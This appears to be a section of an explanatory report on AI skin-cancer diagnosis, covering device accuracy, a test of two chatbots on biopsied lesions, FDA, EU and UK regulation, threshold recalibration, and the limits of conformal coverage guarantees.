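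CancerNetwork (2024) reported a subgroup analysis in which 28% of participants had skin types IV to VI. Sensitivity was 96% for types I to III and 92% for types IV to VI. The estimate for types IV to VI is based on 48 cancers, so the true value could be between about 80% and 98%. Combining the three types also hides any drop in sensitivity for types V and VI.

MelaFind, an earlier device that dermatologists used on suspicious moles, had a specificity of 10% and was withdrawn from sale because of it, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care*. If 94 of 100 patients have harmless lesions, a device with that specificity flags about 85 of the 94. Nevisense, another earlier device, has a specificity of 34% and is still on the market.

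### Showing the photograph to a chatbot

Patients and doctors can also show a lesion to a general-purpose chatbot. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 for *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*. He gave both models a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 biopsied lesions. They had to choose among six diagnoses or answer "unsure", state their confidence, and judge whether the patient could safely go home without further care. For comparison, he retrained an image network from 2015 on 68,011 skin images, leaving out all photographs of the test patients.

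| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, 200 lesions | 42% | 42% | 62% |
| Melanoma recognised, 30 lesions | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Mole recognised, 50 lesions | 16 | 33 | 37 |

Neither chatbot refused a case. Both called an early melanoma on an ear a harmless keratosis and said the patient could be discharged. GPT-6 Astra called another melanoma a basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence, so its stated confidence is a poor basis for deferral. Similarly, Dolphin and Knowles found that older chatbots gave nearly the same confidence rating to every case.

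The kind of error a model makes matters as much as its accuracy. GPT-6 Astra misclassified 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, which would still lead to a biopsy. The image network was the most accurate of the three, but it misclassified 14 of the melanomas as moles or keratoses. If it cleared lesions based on its top diagnosis alone, it would miss nearly half the melanomas.

Doctors had found all 200 lesions worrying enough to biopsy, so the lesions were harder to diagnose than most that people photograph. Lynch does not report results by skin tone, so it is unclear whether the chatbots make more errors on patients with dark skin. Newer chatbots may do better, but a clinic would have to repeat the test for each version.

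Models built for dermatology do better. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study of 652 physicians on 1,117 cases. The best version of the PanDerm model was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the physicians and 74.2% for those with more than ten years' experience. In separating benign from malignant lesions, it had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 70%, far below DERM's targets. A developer could raise the sensitivity by lowering the threshold for malignancy, but the model would then flag more harmless lesions.

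### What the rules require

In an order that took effect on April 24, 2026, the FDA moved skin devices such as MelaFind and Nevisense from class III, the strictest category, to class II (*General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, Federal Register, 2026). A manufacturer can get clearance for a new class II device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel thought there was too little information to reclassify the devices. The FDA disagreed, partly because these devices only advise physicians trained in skin cancer.

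The FDA's order requires at least 90% sensitivity for lesions likely to spread, or a clinical reason for accepting less. It also requires evidence that physicians diagnose more accurately with the device than without it. The order does not cover using a device alone or to triage patients, and the FDA says it would need more data to consider those uses, so a US developer could not rely on this route for a device that discharges patients, as DERM does.

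In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software falls in class III if its diagnostic decisions could lead to death or irreversible harm, and DERM has a class III mark. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI devices that need outside certification. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2027 as the date these requirements start to apply to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028, so the date may have changed.

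Great Britain accepts CE marks and has had stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale since June 2025. A CE mark does not entitle a device to NHS use, so DERM is also subject to NICE's conditions and a separate NHS check on digital technology. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), the British Association of Dermatologists asked for stronger regulation and better data.

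| | US: skin devices under the 2026 order | EU: device rules and AI Act | UK: conditions on DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Labelling gives confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity | Instructions state accuracy and known risks | Company collects accuracy data for three years |
| Human oversight | Trained physician decides; no standalone use | People can understand, override and stop the system | Autonomous discharge allowed, but a clinician reviews cases in black or brown skin |
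| Subgroups | Results by age, body site and skin phototype | Performance for relevant groups, where appropriate | Accuracy data for Fitzpatrick types V and VI |
| Changes | New submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Certifier approves changes that could affect safety or performance | Company tells NICE about significant changes |

None of these entries requires an uncertainty estimate for each patient. A confidence interval around sensitivity describes average performance across patients, and a device can meet the requirement without ever abstaining. If a developer does show prediction sets, the FDA order requires labelling that helps users interpret every output and warns them about misreading it. The FDA's broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is not binding, but it includes an example model card, which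 is a short public summary of a model. Such a card would be a good place to report coverage, answer rate and selective error for each skin type.

### Does a new threshold make a new device?

Recalibrating a threshold does not alter the neural network, but it can change which patients are sent home. Regulators should therefore treat recalibration as a change to the device, and the FDA's order supports this reading. The FDA reviews intentional changes to a cleared device's algorithm when the law requires a new submission. A small adjustment may not require one, but a change in the share of cancer patients sent home probably would.

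A system that updates its threshold after every patient, as in Gibbs and Candès's method, is harder to get approved than one with a fixed threshold. The FDA says that an algorithm that is not fixed would very likely raise different questions of safety, which would keep it out of the new class II category. DERM, MelaFind and Nevisense all have fixed algorithms.

A manufacturer can describe future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as Fox explains in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan for recalibration could specify how the clinic collects its local cases, the formula for the threshold, the range in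 which the threshold may move, and a test on separate cases before use. For example, the plan might allow the new threshold only if the program clears none of 59 melanomas not used for recalibration, and require that clinicians review every case if the test fails. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning, if the developer specified the changes at the first certification.

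Careful records of algorithm versions also matter for judging the evidence. DERM's developers changed the algorithm partway through Thomas and colleagues' study, as Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary. A sensitivity figure pooled across both versions might not be accurate for either. In its evidence plan, NICE therefore asks which version a study tested and how the company will monitor future updates.

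### Is a conformal guarantee good safety evidence?

A conformal guarantee appeals to an assessor because a hospital can check it on local cases without knowing how the program works, which may be a trade secret. A hospital can check DERM's sensitivity just as easily without conformal prediction, but the method adds a way to choose the threshold from a limited number of cases, with a known chance of error.

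If the developer sets thresholds by skin type but has too few melanomas on type V and VI skin to set one for those types, the program clears no patients who have them. NICE reached the same result by requiring a health professional to review every case in black or brown skin. This protection disappears if the developer uses one threshold for everyone, so an assessor has to ask which groups have their own threshold.

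The main objection is that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and can create false confidence. With nine calibration melanomas, a developer can truthfully claim 90% coverage of melanoma, which seems to meet the FDA's 90% sensitivity floor. But there is a 39% chance that true coverage is below 90%, and a 5% chance that it is below 72%. The best response is to require a stronger guarantee. If the developer calibrates on 29 melanomas and sets the threshold at their highest score, it can be 95% confident that true coverage is at least 90%.

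A new camera or clinic can lower coverage below the level that conformal prediction guarantees, and the guarantee doesn't account for melanomas that nobody biopsied and the records call moles. A sensitivity figure from a clinical trial has the same weaknesses, but the guarantee comes with a mathematical proof, and readers may take that as a reason to check less. An assessor can guard against this by treating the guarantee as a way to set the threshold and basing approval on how many cancers the program missed among new local cases, including a random sample of the patients it sent home.
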